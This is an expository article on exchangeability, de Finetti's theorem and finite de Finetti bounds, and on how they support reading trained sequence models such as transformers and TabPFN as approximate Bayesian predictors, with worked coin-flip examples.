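# Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem as a justification for treating sequence models as Bayesian predictors

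## Exchangeable data, posterior predictions and sequence models

A sequence model reads a series of items, such as words, coin flips or table rows, and outputs a probability for each possible next item. Researchers often describe trained sequence models as approximate Bayesian predictors, meaning that their outputs are close to those obtained by placing a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, updating it on the items so far, and averaging over the remaining uncertainty. Most sequence models do not explicitly perform these steps, so the description needs a justification. The usual one relies on exchangeability, a symmetry of the data, and on de Finetti's theorem, which connects this symmetry to a hidden parameter.

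A sequence of random observations is *exchangeable* if its joint probability stays the same under every reordering $\sigma$ of its elements:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(n)}).$$

An endless sequence is *infinitely exchangeable* if this holds for every finite stretch of it.

### Exchangeability and independence

Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin. One kind lands heads with probability 3/4, the other with probability 1/4. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it repeatedly. The probability of heads then tails is the average of 3/4 × 1/4 and 1/4 × 3/4, which is 3/16, and tails then heads has the same probability. The order of the flips carries no information about the coin, and the sequence is exchangeable.

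The flips are nevertheless dependent. Two heads in a row have probability 5/16 (the average of 9/16 and 1/16), whereas independent flips with the same overall rate of heads would give 1/4. Seeing one head raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 5/8, because the first flip is evidence about which coin is in play, not because it physically affects the second. Fortini and Petrone, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, point out that a Bayesian who assumed independence here would be assuming that nothing can be learned from the data, since the prediction for the next flip would stay the same whatever came before. Independent flips of a coin with known bias are also exchangeable, but they are a special case in which earlier flips add no information about the bias.

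*BRUNO* (Korshunova, Degrave and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example with normally distributed measurements. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has the same covariance ρ, where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. We get the same distribution if we draw a hidden centre θ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ρ, then draw each measurement independently from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1 − ρ. Given the first n measurements, the expected value of the next is their average multiplied by nρ/(nρ + 1 − ρ). With ρ = 1/2, the expected value after one measurement is half of that measurement, and after ten it is ten elevenths of their average.

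### The Beta-Bernoulli model

Suppose the drawer now holds coins of every bias, and the chosen coin lands heads with probability θ. The *prior* is the distribution of θ before any flips. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed flips given θ, which is $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$ for a particular sequence of n flips with h heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales to give the *posterior*, the distribution of θ after the flips.

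A convenient prior is the Beta distribution with positive parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. Setting a = b = 1 makes every bias equally likely. Multiplying by the likelihood gives

$$\theta^{a+h-1}(1-\theta)^{b+n-h-1},$$

which is again the shape of a Beta distribution, now with parameters a + h and b + n − h.

The *posterior predictive distribution* is the probability of the next observation given those seen, averaged over the posterior. If θ were known, the chance of heads on the next flip would be θ, so the average is the posterior mean. A Beta distribution with parameters α and β has mean α/(α + β), and therefore

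$$P(\text{heads next}\mid h\text{ heads in }n\text{ flips})=\frac{a+h}{a+b+n}.$$

With a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 flips, the predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12, or about 0.67, compared with a raw frequency of 0.70. The prior acts like two extra flips, one head and one tail, so its effect shrinks as real flips accumulate. With 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the prediction is 701/1002, which rounds to 0.70.

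The formula uses only the number of heads and the number of flips, so its predictions are *order-invariant*, meaning they depend on which observations came before but not on their order. Exchangeability is stronger because it constrains the whole sequence of predictions jointly. Under the uniform prior, heads-tails-tails has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 and tails-tails-heads has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, both of which equal 1/12.

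The model also separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the part that more data would remove, which here is the spread of the posterior over θ. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even if θ were known. For the next flip, the epistemic part is exactly 1/(a + b + n + 1) of the total variance. Under the uniform prior, this is 1/3 before the first flip and 1/13 after ten flips.

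A single prediction does not reveal this split. A coin known to be fair and an untested coin with a uniform prior both have a predicted probability of 1/2 for heads, but only the untested coin is worth flipping to learn about its bias. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) uses a similar pair of coins to show what a decision-maker loses by looking only one step ahead.

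### Sequence models, log loss and in-context learning

By the chain rule of probability, any joint probability splits into one-step predictions, with one factor for each item. For a sequence of three items u, v and w,

$$p(u,v,w)=p(u)\times p(v\mid u)\times p(w\mid u,v).$$

An *autoregressive* sequence model outputs the factors on the right-hand side one at a time. Its *predictive rule* is the full set of these predictions, one for every possible history. Because the factors multiply to the joint probability, a predictive rule determines the distribution of the whole sequence. The Beta-Bernoulli formula is one such rule. A transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, gives another, usually with millions or billions of adjustable weights in place of a and b.

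Training changes the weights to lower the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 8/12 for heads has a loss of 0.41 if heads comes up and 1.10 if tails does. For three flips of a coin whose bias comes from the uniform prior, the rule (1 + h)/(2 + n) has an average total loss of 1.94. A rule that always predicts 1/2 has an average total loss of 2.08 because it ignores the earlier flips.

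In the cleanest experiments, researchers generate each training sequence by drawing a new hidden parameter, such as a coin's bias, and sampling the sequence from it. Each draw of the parameter is a *task*, and the distribution of tasks is the *training prior*. After training, the model receives flips of a new coin, and its predictions change with those flips while its weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context learning*. In language models, the input is typically a prompt with a few worked examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* treats the ability of GPT-3 and similar models to pick up a task from such examples as inference about a concept that the examples share. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) observe in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that numerous works have since postulated that in-context learning is approximately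 Bayesian. The coin example makes this easy to believe, because the predictions from the formula (a + h)/(a + b + n) improve as flips come in, even though the formula never changes.

### The argument in five steps

1. The observations in each sequence are infinitely exchangeable: their order carries no information, and the sequence could in principle go on for ever.
2. So there is a hidden parameter θ with a prior distribution and, given θ, the observations are independent draws from one distribution.
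3. So the true probability of the next observation, given the earlier ones, is a posterior predictive probability under that prior.
4. Training on log loss brings the model's one-step predictions close to those true probabilities.
5. So the trained model approximates Bayesian prediction under the prior in step 2.

The first step is to assume that the data are exchangeable. This holds by construction when researchers draw a hidden parameter and then generate independent observations from it. For text or medical records, someone has to judge whether it holds and for which units. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, expect question-and-answer pairs to be exchangeable, but not the tokens within them (the words and word fragments that a language model reads one by one). That seems right, because shuffling the words in a sentence usually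 changes or destroys its meaning.

Steps 2 and 3 are mathematics. The existence of θ and its prior π is de Finetti's theorem, and the posterior predictive form follows from it in one line. Divide the probability of the first n + 1 observations by the probability of the first n:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\frac{\int p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid\theta)\,\pi(d\theta)}{\int\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid\theta)\,\pi(d\theta)}=\int p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,\pi(d\theta\mid x_{1:n}).$$

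Here $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first n observations, and the last equality is Bayes' rule. No neural network has appeared yet.

Step 4 combines a theorem with an empirical claim. The true conditional distribution provably minimises expected log loss, but whether a particular finite network gets close to it after finite training has to be tested. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) make the same distinction in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* With unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation, a transformer's predictions would exactly match the posterior predictive distribution, but a real transformer only approximates it. In their simplest case, the Beta-Bernoulli model, they trained a transformer on binary sequences whose probability of a one was drawn from a uniform prior, then gave it 32 observations, of which 5 were ones. The exact posterior is a Beta distribution with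 parameters 6 and 28, and the distribution they recovered from the network's simulated continuations matched it closely. This is good evidence about that network, but it doesn't prove that a larger network trained on messier data would behave the same way.

The conclusion in step 5 depends on this empirical part and on what "approximates" covers. An undated note, *A Research Question*, gives a usable reading: on data consistent with the training mixture, the model's predictions are very close to those of exact Bayesian inference. This leaves open how the model predicts on other data. In the note's example, every training sequence comes from a source that produces the first of two symbols either a third or two thirds of the time, and the test sequence contains both symbols in equal shares. An exact Bayesian with that prior would give the two sources odds of $2^{d}$, where d is the surplus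 of one symbol over the other, so a surplus of four would mean odds of 16 to 1 in favour of a wrong source. A trained network might do the same, better or much worse, because long balanced sequences are so rare in its training data that they barely affect its loss.

### Who has made the argument

The first three steps are older than neural networks. De Finetti held that probability belongs to observable events, and that parameters are a tool for getting from past observations to predictions. He used exchangeability to describe the information of the person making the prediction. Fortini and Petrone explain this with an urn of white and coloured balls in unknown proportion. The urn's composition is fixed, but a person who judges the order of the draws to be uninformative will assign the same probabilities as if someone had picked the composition at random from a prior.

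In machine learning, Korshunova and colleagues built a recurrent neural network whose joint distribution is exchangeable by design. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a summary forward. They trained it on sequences of 20 images from a single class, without class labels, so it had to infer the class implicitly to predict well. On their reading of de Finetti's theorem, a network that learns to fit sequences with an exchangeable model also learns to infer the unseen causes that the items share, without being explicitly trained to.

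Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) started with the prior in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. They trained transformers, which they called *prior-data fitted networks* (PFNs), on many simulated data sets. For each one, the training procedure draws a task from a chosen prior, generates labelled points from it, hides some of the labels, and scores the network's predictions for them. The simulation already includes a hidden parameter, so the method does not need de Finetti's theorem to supply one. How closely the network matches the Bayesian prediction depends on how well training works. For Gaussian processes, a family of models over functions whose exact predictions are computable, the network's means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The same method underlies TabPFN, a widely used model for prediction on small tables.

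Ye and Namkoong give the fullest statement of the whole argument. They call their observation "tautological" and credit it to de Finetti. That is a fair description of the link between exchangeable sequences and Bayesian models, but less so of the claim that a given trained transformer is such a model. They treat that as something to achieve in their experiments, where they try different ways of encouraging exchangeability.

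The papers also differ on what must be exchangeable. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, assumes that the examples within a task are exchangeable. If a real transformer's predictions change with the order of the examples in its prompt, Fan treats this as an approximation error rather than a failure of the assumption. Korshunova and colleagues apply the condition to the model instead. If a model's own predictive rule defines an exchangeable sequence, de Finetti's theorem applies to the model directly, however well or badly it was trained. Korshunova (2018) wrote in a blog post on *BRUNO* that one might not know the corresponding Bayesian model but can be sure that it exists. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) states that the theorem's representation applies to a transformer only if the transformer's own joint distribution is exchangeable.

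Either of these claims can be true of a model without the other. The rule (5 + h)/(10 + n) is Bayesian, with a Beta prior concentrated around fair coins, but it is wrong for coins drawn from a uniform prior: after 7 heads in 10 flips it gives 0.60, when the correct figure is 0.67. A trained transformer could stay within a thousandth of the correct figure for every history up to some length and still give slightly different predictions for two orderings of the same flips, in which case no prior would reproduce its predictions exactly.

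In *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference*, Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the two readings of a prediction, as part of the definition of a distribution and as an estimate of an unknown one. Their first example is the observed frequency, h/n for a coin that lands heads h times in n flips. This is a sensible estimate of the coin's bias and converges to the true value, but it fails as a predictive rule. After one head it gives heads a probability of 1, so every later flip repeats the first, and seven heads in ten flips could never occur.

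## What de Finetti's theorem proves, and what it requires of one-step predictions

The frequency rule predicts heads with probability h/n after h heads in n flips, so every flip repeats the first. It has a Bayesian description once someone supplies a first prediction. If that prediction is 1/2, the only possible sequences are all heads and all tails, each with probability 1/2, and reordering the flips doesn't change a sequence's probability. Picking a coin at random from a drawer with one two-headed coin and one two-tailed coin, then flipping it repeatedly, produces the same distribution, although the rule is defined without reference to a drawer. De Finetti proved in the 1930s that every infinitely exchangeable sequence of flips has the same distribution as repeated flips of a coin picked at random from some mixture of coins, and that only one mixture fits.

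### The theorem for coin flips

Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) review the theorem and its variants in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let h be the number of ones among the first n flips. If the sequence is infinitely exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution π on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every sequence of results,

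$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,\pi(d\theta).$$

The right-hand side describes drawing a bias θ from π and then making independent flips of a coin with that bias. Conversely, every such mixture is exchangeable, because the integral depends on the flips only through h.

Bernardo and Smith (2000) give a short proof in *Bayesian Theory* that needs little more than an urn. Choose a number N larger than n, and suppose someone reveals only the total number H of ones in the first N flips. By exchangeability, every arrangement of those H ones among the N places is equally likely. Reading the flips in order is therefore like drawing balls without replacement from an urn that holds H balls marked 1 and N − H marked 0. The chance that the first n draws give a particular sequence with h ones is

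$$\frac{H(H-1)\cdots(H-h+1)\;\times\;(N-H)(N-H-1)\cdots(N-H-(n-h)+1)}{N(N-1)\cdots(N-n+1)}.$$

Averaging this over the distribution of H gives the probability of the sequence, with no approximation so far.

As N grows with n fixed, drawing without replacement becomes almost the same as drawing with replacement, because removing a few balls from a large urn barely changes its contents. For an urn with 60% ones, the sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability 0.167 with 10 balls and 0.1442 with 1,000, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.1440 for independent draws. In general, the fraction above approaches $(H/N)^h(1-H/N)^{n-h}$, and the error shrinks at the same rate whatever H is.

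That leaves the distribution of the proportion H/N. Each N gives one distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and Helly's theorem guarantees that some subsequence of these distributions converges to a limit, π. This π is unique because the probability of n ones in a row equals the average of $\theta^n$ under π, and these averages, taken for all n, determine a distribution on a bounded interval.

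Take the rule (1 + h)/(2 + n) as an example. Multiplying out its predictions shows that every total H from 0 to N has the same probability, 1/(N + 1). The proportion H/N is therefore equally likely to be 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. As N grows, its distribution approaches the uniform distribution on [0, 1], which is the prior, recovered from the predictions alone.

### Observations of any kind

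A coin has one unknown number. For a die the hidden quantity is a set of six probabilities, and for a measurement it is a whole distribution over the real numbers. Hewitt and Savage (1955) extended the theorem to such cases in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*. Let F stand for a distribution over possible observations. For an infinitely exchangeable sequence there is exactly one prior π, now a distribution over distributions, such that

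$$P(X_1\in A_1,\dots,X_n\in A_n)=\int F(A_1)\cdots F(A_n)\,\pi(dF)$$

for every n and all sets of outcomes $A_1,\dots,A_n$ to which the model assigns probabilities.

Hewitt and Savage assumed that the observations lie in a compact Hausdorff space, such as a finite set or a closed interval. Other versions cover Polish spaces, which include the real line, vectors of real numbers and strings of text. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because there is a metric space on which an exchangeable sequence has no de Finetti representation, though this exception does not arise for data stored on a computer.

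The proof by Hewitt and Savage rests on a geometric idea. The average of two exchangeable distributions is exchangeable, so these distributions form a convex set. The corners of the set are the distributions of independent draws from a single F, which nobody can obtain by averaging two different exchangeable distributions. Every other point is a weighted average of corners, and the weights are the prior. (A weaker symmetry leads in a similar way to mixtures of Markov chains.)

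### The parameter as a long-run frequency

In the proof for coin flips, π came from the proportion of ones in longer and longer stretches, and the parameter θ is the limit of that proportion. Fortini and Petrone make this part of the theorem. With probability one, the observed frequencies in an infinitely exchangeable sequence converge, the limit can differ from one sequence to another, and its distribution is the prior. For general observations, the limit is a random distribution called the *directing measure*, from which the observations are independent draws.

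The limiting frequency is random because nobody knows before the flips which coin will come from the drawer. This is consistent with the law of large numbers, since the frequency for any one coin still settles at that coin's bias.

A person who saw the whole endless sequence would therefore know θ exactly, so uncertainty about θ is uncertainty about unseen data. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the posterior under a uniform prior gives a probability of about 0.89 that θ exceeds 1/2, which is also the probability that heads will make up more than half of future flips in the long run. Ye and Namkoong give the example of a system that asks a patient a series of questions. Its uncertainty about the patient's mental state is uncertainty about answers the patient has not yet given. They prefer this description because the answers are observable in principle, whereas a mental state is hard to define as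 a parameter.

### Finite sequences

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. If an urn holds one ball marked 0 and one marked 1, and both are drawn without replacement, the result is 01 or 10, each with probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. No mixture of independent, identically distributed draws produces this. Let θ be the probability of drawing a 1. Two ones never occur, so the average of θ² would have to be zero, which puts the whole prior at θ = 0. But two zeros never occur either, which by the same reasoning puts the whole prior at θ = 1. Gavalakis and colleagues credit the example to the statistician Persi Diaconis.

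The obstacle is negative dependence. In a mixture of coins, the covariance between two flips equals the variance of θ, which cannot be negative, so a head never makes the next head less likely. But in the urn, drawing a 1 rules out another 1. Among n exchangeable variables, the correlation between any two can be as low as −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two draws and about −0.001 for a thousand. In an infinite sequence it cannot be negative, which is why the normal example from Korshunova and colleagues required ρ ≥ 0.

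Some exchangeable sequences cannot be extended by even one variable and remain exchangeable. Bernardo and Smith give an example with three variables, exactly two of which equal 1, where the three possible arrangements are equally likely. Suppose a fourth variable could be added while keeping the sequence exchangeable. Then 0110 would have the same probability as 0011, which is zero because 001 never occurs. So 011 would always be followed by 1, and 0111 would have probability 1/3. By exchangeability, 1110 would also have probability 1/3, which is impossible because 111 never occurs.

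Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan give a short proof, in *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors*, that the mixture formula holds for every finite exchangeable sequence if the weights may be negative. For the two-ball urn, one solution puts weight 2 on a fair coin and −1/2 each on a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. Nobody can draw a coin with probability −1/2, so the Bayesian interpretation is lost.

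A small part of a long finite sequence comes much closer to a true mixture. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) bounded the distance between the distribution of the first k of n exchangeable observations and the nearest mixture of independent draws. The distance is at most 2ck/n when each observation has c possible values, and at most k(k − 1)/n whatever the number of values.

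These figures depend on how one defines distance. Diaconis and Freedman's bounds use *twice* the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Without the doubling, the bounds are ck/n and k(k − 1)/2n. Gavalakis and colleagues define the distance with the doubling but give the general bound as k(k − 1)/2n, which the two-ball urn shows is incorrect. The two draws differ with probability 1, whereas two independent flips differ with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is at most 1/2. The gap is therefore at least 1/2 for every mixture. Since k(k − 1)/2n is also 1/2 when k = n = 2, the bound holds only without the doubling.

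For the first 10 of 1,000 exchangeable coin flips, some mixture of independent flips matches the probability of every event about those 10 to within 2 × 10/1000 = 0.02. If the observations can take any number of values, the bound is 0.045. For the first 100 of 1,000, the bound is 0.2 for coins and 4.95 in general. The bound of 4.95 is useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

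The general bound grows with the square of k for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. Drawing without replacement from an urn of n different balls never gives a repeat. Drawing with replacement from 365 balls gives at least one repeat in 23 draws with probability just over 1/2. A mixture of independent draws can therefore be badly wrong about repeats once k approaches the square root of n. *Generalized Symmetric Polynomials and an Approximate De Finetti Representation* (Bobkov, 2005) shows that events such as repeats cause this quadratic growth. For events that put a separate condition on each observation, the gap is at most a constant times k/n, however many values each observation can take (the proof gives a constant of 16).

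For a sequence model, a more natural measure is *relative entropy*. This is the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when the data come from another. Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2023) proved a bound of this kind in *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems*. If each observation has c possible values, some mixture of independent draws has an extra loss over the first k observations of at most

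$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2(n-k+1)}\,\log c.$$

For 10 of 1,000 coin flips, this comes to a total of 0.031 over the ten predictions, so a Bayesian forecaster with a suitable prior would lose almost nothing. The approximation is safe for a short prompt drawn from a large pool of examples, but not for a small table that someone shuffles and reads to the end, because the rows are then sampled without replacement until none are left.

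### The martingale property

An autoregressive model outputs predictions rather than a prior, so the theorem becomes more useful when restated in terms of them. Let $p_n$ be the predicted probability of heads on flip n + 1, given the first n flips. With those same n flips in hand, one can also ask for the probability of heads on flip n + 2. Exchangeability makes the two equal, because swapping the two future flips leaves every joint probability unchanged:

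$$P(X_{n+2}=1\mid x_{1:n})=P(X_{n+1}=1\mid x_{1:n})=p_n.$$

The left-hand side is also the average of the next prediction, $p_{n+1}$, over the two possible results of flip n + 1. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}\right]=p_n.$$

This is the *martingale property*, which means that the expected value of tomorrow's prediction, given today's data, equals today's prediction. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the uniform-prior rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. The next flip changes this to 9/13 if heads and 8/13 if tails, so the expected value is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3. A forecaster who expected tomorrow's probability to be higher would already have a reason to raise today's.

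The argument works for any event and any later observation, so all future observations have the same distribution given the past. Statisticians call such a sequence *conditionally identically distributed* (c.i.d.). A sequence is c.i.d. exactly when the predicted probability of every event is a martingale.

The martingale property also forces the predictions to converge. Changes in a martingale at different steps are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the latest prediction. That variance cannot exceed 1/4 because a probability lies between 0 and 1, so the expected squared changes sum to at most 1/4 over the whole infinite sequence. Doob's martingale convergence theorem then implies that the predictions converge with probability one. Under the uniform prior, the sum is 1/12, the variance of θ. The first flip contributes a third of this sum, and the first ten flips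 contribute five sixths.

The predictions converge to the same limit as the observed frequencies, which is the directing measure. In Fortini and Petrone's account, the posterior expresses uncertainty about this limit. The convergence holds with probability one under the rule's own distribution, so the guarantee covers sequences that the rule itself would generate, but data from another source may behave differently.

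The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. For example, a forecaster might start at 1/2 and after each flip move the prediction halfway towards the result, so that the first flip takes it to 3/4 if heads or 1/4 if tails. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected change is always zero, so the predictions form a martingale. But recent flips count for more than old ones. With 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the sequence 011 has probability 5/64 and 110 has probability 3/64, while exchangeability requires the two to be equal.

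Changing only the step size makes this rule exchangeable. The Beta-Bernoulli rule also moves the prediction part of the way towards each result, but by a fraction 1/(a + b + n + 1) that shrinks as the number of flips n grows, which gives old and new flips equal weight. When every step covers half the distance, the predictions can converge only to 0 or 1, so sequences sampled from them eventually become all heads or all tails.

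The halfway rule lacks stationarity, the property that a stretch of the sequence has the same distribution wherever it starts. A c.i.d. sequence that is also stationary is exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone describe a c.i.d. sequence that is not stationary as *asymptotically exchangeable*, meaning that its distant future looks like an exchangeable sequence, with a prior that depends on the predictive rule. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) rank still weaker conditions by strength in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*.

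### Which predictive rules are exchangeable

In *Exchangeability, Predictive Distributions and Parametric Models*, Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini (2000) determined exactly what a predictive rule must satisfy for its sequence to be exchangeable. De Finetti had published the binary case in 1952. There are two conditions, and both must hold for every history, apart from a set of histories with probability zero:

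- **Order-invariance.** The next-step prediction is the same for every reordering of the history.
- **Two-step symmetry.** Given the history, the next two observations have the same joint distribution in either order.

For observations with separate values a and b, two-step symmetry means

$$p(a\mid x_{1:n})\,p(b\mid x_{1:n},a)=p(b\mid x_{1:n})\,p(a\mid x_{1:n},b),$$

and this includes the case n = 0, where there is no history yet.

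An exchangeable rule clearly meets both conditions. The converse is more surprising, because neither condition involves swaps between distant observations. Two-step symmetry means that swapping the last two observations of a sequence leaves its probability unchanged. Order-invariance means that the swap doesn't change any later prediction, so the probability of a longer sequence also stays the same. Any reordering is a series of swaps between neighbours, so the rule is exchangeable.

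Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini show with two small examples that neither condition implies the other. In one, the first two flips are independent and every later prediction is the observed frequency, so the predictions are order-invariant. But the sequence is not exchangeable. If the coin is fair for the first two flips, 010 has probability 1/8, while 001 has probability zero because the rule gives a one no chance after two zeros. The extra independent flip breaks the exchangeability of the version at the start of this section, which used the observed frequency from the second flip onwards.

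The other example has two-step symmetry without order-invariance. In a version with coins, the first flip is fair, and every later flip lands heads with probability 3/4 if the first was heads and 1/4 if it was tails. The next two flips are always interchangeable, yet the predicted probability of heads is 3/4 after heads-tails and 1/4 after tails-heads.

A table of joint probabilities for the next two observations shows how two-step symmetry relates to the martingale property. Its rows are the possible values of the first observation, and its columns are those of the second. The martingale property means that each value's row total equals its column total. Two-step symmetry means that the table is unchanged when reflected across its diagonal. The two conditions are equivalent in a 2 × 2 table, so for binary data an order-invariant rule with the martingale property is exchangeable.

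With three possible values, a sequence can satisfy both order-invariance and the martingale property without being exchangeable. In one example, the first observation is A, B or C with equal probability, and every later observation is the letter that follows the first, with A following C. The only possible sequences are ABBB..., BCCC... and CAAA.... Order-invariance holds trivially, because no two possible histories are reorderings of each other. The martingale property holds too, since the third observation always equals the second. But the sequence is not exchangeable, because A then B has probability 1/3 while B then A has probability 0. Someone who tested a language model only for order-invariance and the martingale property could therefore miss a failure of exchangeability.

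Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini also use their result to identify an error in a textbook formula. The formula predicts counts, such as the number of calls in an hour, from a Poisson model with unknown rate θ and an "improper" prior proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta}$, whose total is infinite. After one or more observations, the formula gives sensible probabilities, and each prediction looks Bayesian on its own. But no exchangeable sequence has these predictions. Two-step symmetry at the start would determine the first prediction up to a constant factor, and its probabilities would fall off like $1/\sqrt{x}$ for large counts x. Their sum is infinite, so no valid first prediction exists.

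Checking whether a proposed prediction rule meets the two conditions is much easier than inventing one that does. According to *Asymptotics of Predictive Distributions*, very little is known about the general form of the predictions in an exchangeable sequence. This is a good reason to specify a prior and a likelihood even when prediction is the only goal, because the resulting predictions meet both conditions automatically.

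### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a parameter exists, but describing it may take very many numbers. For a coin, one number is enough because it describes any distribution over two outcomes. For a choice among 50,000 words, F has 49,999 free probabilities. For real-valued measurements, no finite list of numbers is enough in general.

A low-dimensional parameter requires a further assumption, and Fortini and Petrone state one in terms of predictions. Suppose the predictions depend on the data only through a summary, such as the average, and small changes in the summary never cause abrupt changes in the predictions. Then, under suitable continuity conditions, F belongs to a parametric family whose parameter is the limit of the summary. For normal measurements with known variance and a normal prior on their mean, the summary is the average of the measurements so far,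 and the parameter is their long-run average.

Assumptions about predictions can also narrow down the prior. If an exchangeable sequence has more than two categories, and the predicted probability of each category depends only on its own count and the total number of observations $n$, then under mild conditions the prediction for category $j$ must be $(a_j+n_j)/(a+n)$. Here $n_j$ is the count of category $j$, the $a_j$ are constants and $a$ is their sum. This rule extends the Beta-Bernoulli rule to more than two categories, and it does not follow from exchangeability alone.

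The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the prior is sensible. The prior given by the drawer of two-headed and two-tailed coins satisfies every condition in this section, although a single tail after a head would contradict it. A prior concentrated entirely on θ = 1/2 also satisfies them, and its predictions stay at 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a row.

Finally, the theorem does not describe how to learn the predictions, so it does not imply that a network will find the right ones or that anything inside it will correspond to θ. A program that counts h heads in n flips and outputs (1 + h)/(2 + n) exactly matches Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior, without storing a prior, a likelihood or a posterior. "Bayesian" in this sense describes only the predictions, so it can apply to two programs with very different internal workings.

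### Two readings of the parameter

De Finetti treated the mixture as a way of organising a person's beliefs. Bernardo and Smith agree, and call it "premature and mysterious" to begin an analysis with unknown parameters when we observe only data. On their reading, a person who judges the flips to be exchangeable must reason *as if* there were a coin of unknown bias. The prior expresses beliefs about the frequency of heads in a very long series, and the coin need not have any further property called its bias.

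The other reading takes θ to be a real feature of the world, such as the coin's shape and weighting, so the mixture describes how the data were generated. This is correct when a researcher's program draws θ and generates flips from it, but it is an extra assumption when the data come from patients or web pages. Fortini and Petrone caution that the usual shorthand, in which observations are independent draws from F and F is a draw from π, can misleadingly suggest that a true F exists.

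The realist can reply that people with different priors usually end up with similar predictions, and that a real bias would explain why. De Finetti answered that their predictions agree because they converge to the observed frequency. A frequentist assumes a fixed unknown probability and estimates it by that frequency. Someone who only judges the flips exchangeable will make nearly the same prediction after enough of them, without assuming that such a probability exists. This explains the agreement between forecasters, provided their priors do not exclude the frequency they observe. It does not explain why the frequency was 0.7 and not 0.3, which the realist can attribute to a real bias.

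If a trained model's predictive rule is exchangeable, θ is the long-run frequency in sequences sampled from the model, which may differ from the frequency in the world.

The finite bounds let the subjective reading do without an infinite sequence, which one could object is as unobservable as the bias it replaces. Bernardo and Smith accept that every real investigation has an upper limit on the number of observations, and they treat the infinite sequence as a convenience. In the proof of the finite bounds, the proportion of heads among all n flips takes the place of θ, and the distribution of that proportion serves as the prior. A person who will see only a thousand flips can take θ to be the proportion of heads among them, which anyone can count.

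## Deciding what is exchangeable in the data

The unit of exchangeability is obvious for coins, where it is the flip. For other data someone has to choose it, and the choice determines which reorderings must leave the probability of the data unchanged. The words in a sentence are not exchangeable, but whole sentences in a list of unrelated sentences may well be.

### The unit

Ye and Namkoong call the exchangeable unit a document, meaning a block of tokens such as an image or a question with its answer. De Finetti's theorem applies to the sequence of documents, so the argument holds even if the order of tokens within a document matters.

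Which units to treat as exchangeable depends on the purpose. Topic models, which sort documents by subject, often treat the words of a document as exchangeable, as in an example from Fortini and Petrone. This works because a shuffled article about football is still recognisably about football, but the same assumption would be no use for predicting the next word. The choice also depends on what the analyst knows. Rows of a patient table may be exchangeable for someone who sees only ages and blood pressures, but not for someone who also sees the admission dates and knows that the hospital replaced its equipment halfway through.

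### Observations within a task, and tasks within a prior

Applying a prior-data fitted network to a new table assumes that the rows are independent draws from one unknown distribution and that this distribution is a draw from a prior. *TabClustPFN* (2026) states both assumptions for TabPFN. Either can fail while the other holds.

Suppose every training coin had a bias between 0.4 and 0.6, and the new coin has a bias of 0.9. The new coin's flips are exchangeable, but an exact Bayesian with the training prior will never give heads a probability above 0.6, however many flips it sees. If the new coin's bias instead rises gradually from 0.4 to 0.6 during the sequence, it stays within the range of the training coins, but its flips are not exchangeable.

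We can also apply de Finetti's theorem to the tasks, counting each whole data set as one observation. If the order of the data sets carries no information, and there could be endlessly many, they are independent draws from some distribution over data sets. For simulated tasks, the training prior defines that distribution. The new task has to belong to the same sequence. A researcher who simulates the training tasks knows that they belong together, but the mathematics does not establish that a table from a hospital belongs with them. According to *TSPFN* (2026), which adapts PFNs to physiological recordings, the trained network applies to a new task provided that the task's distribution is consistent with the training prior. A broad prior makes this condition easier to satisfy, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a simulator designed to produce as wide a range of data sets as possible.

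### Inputs with labels

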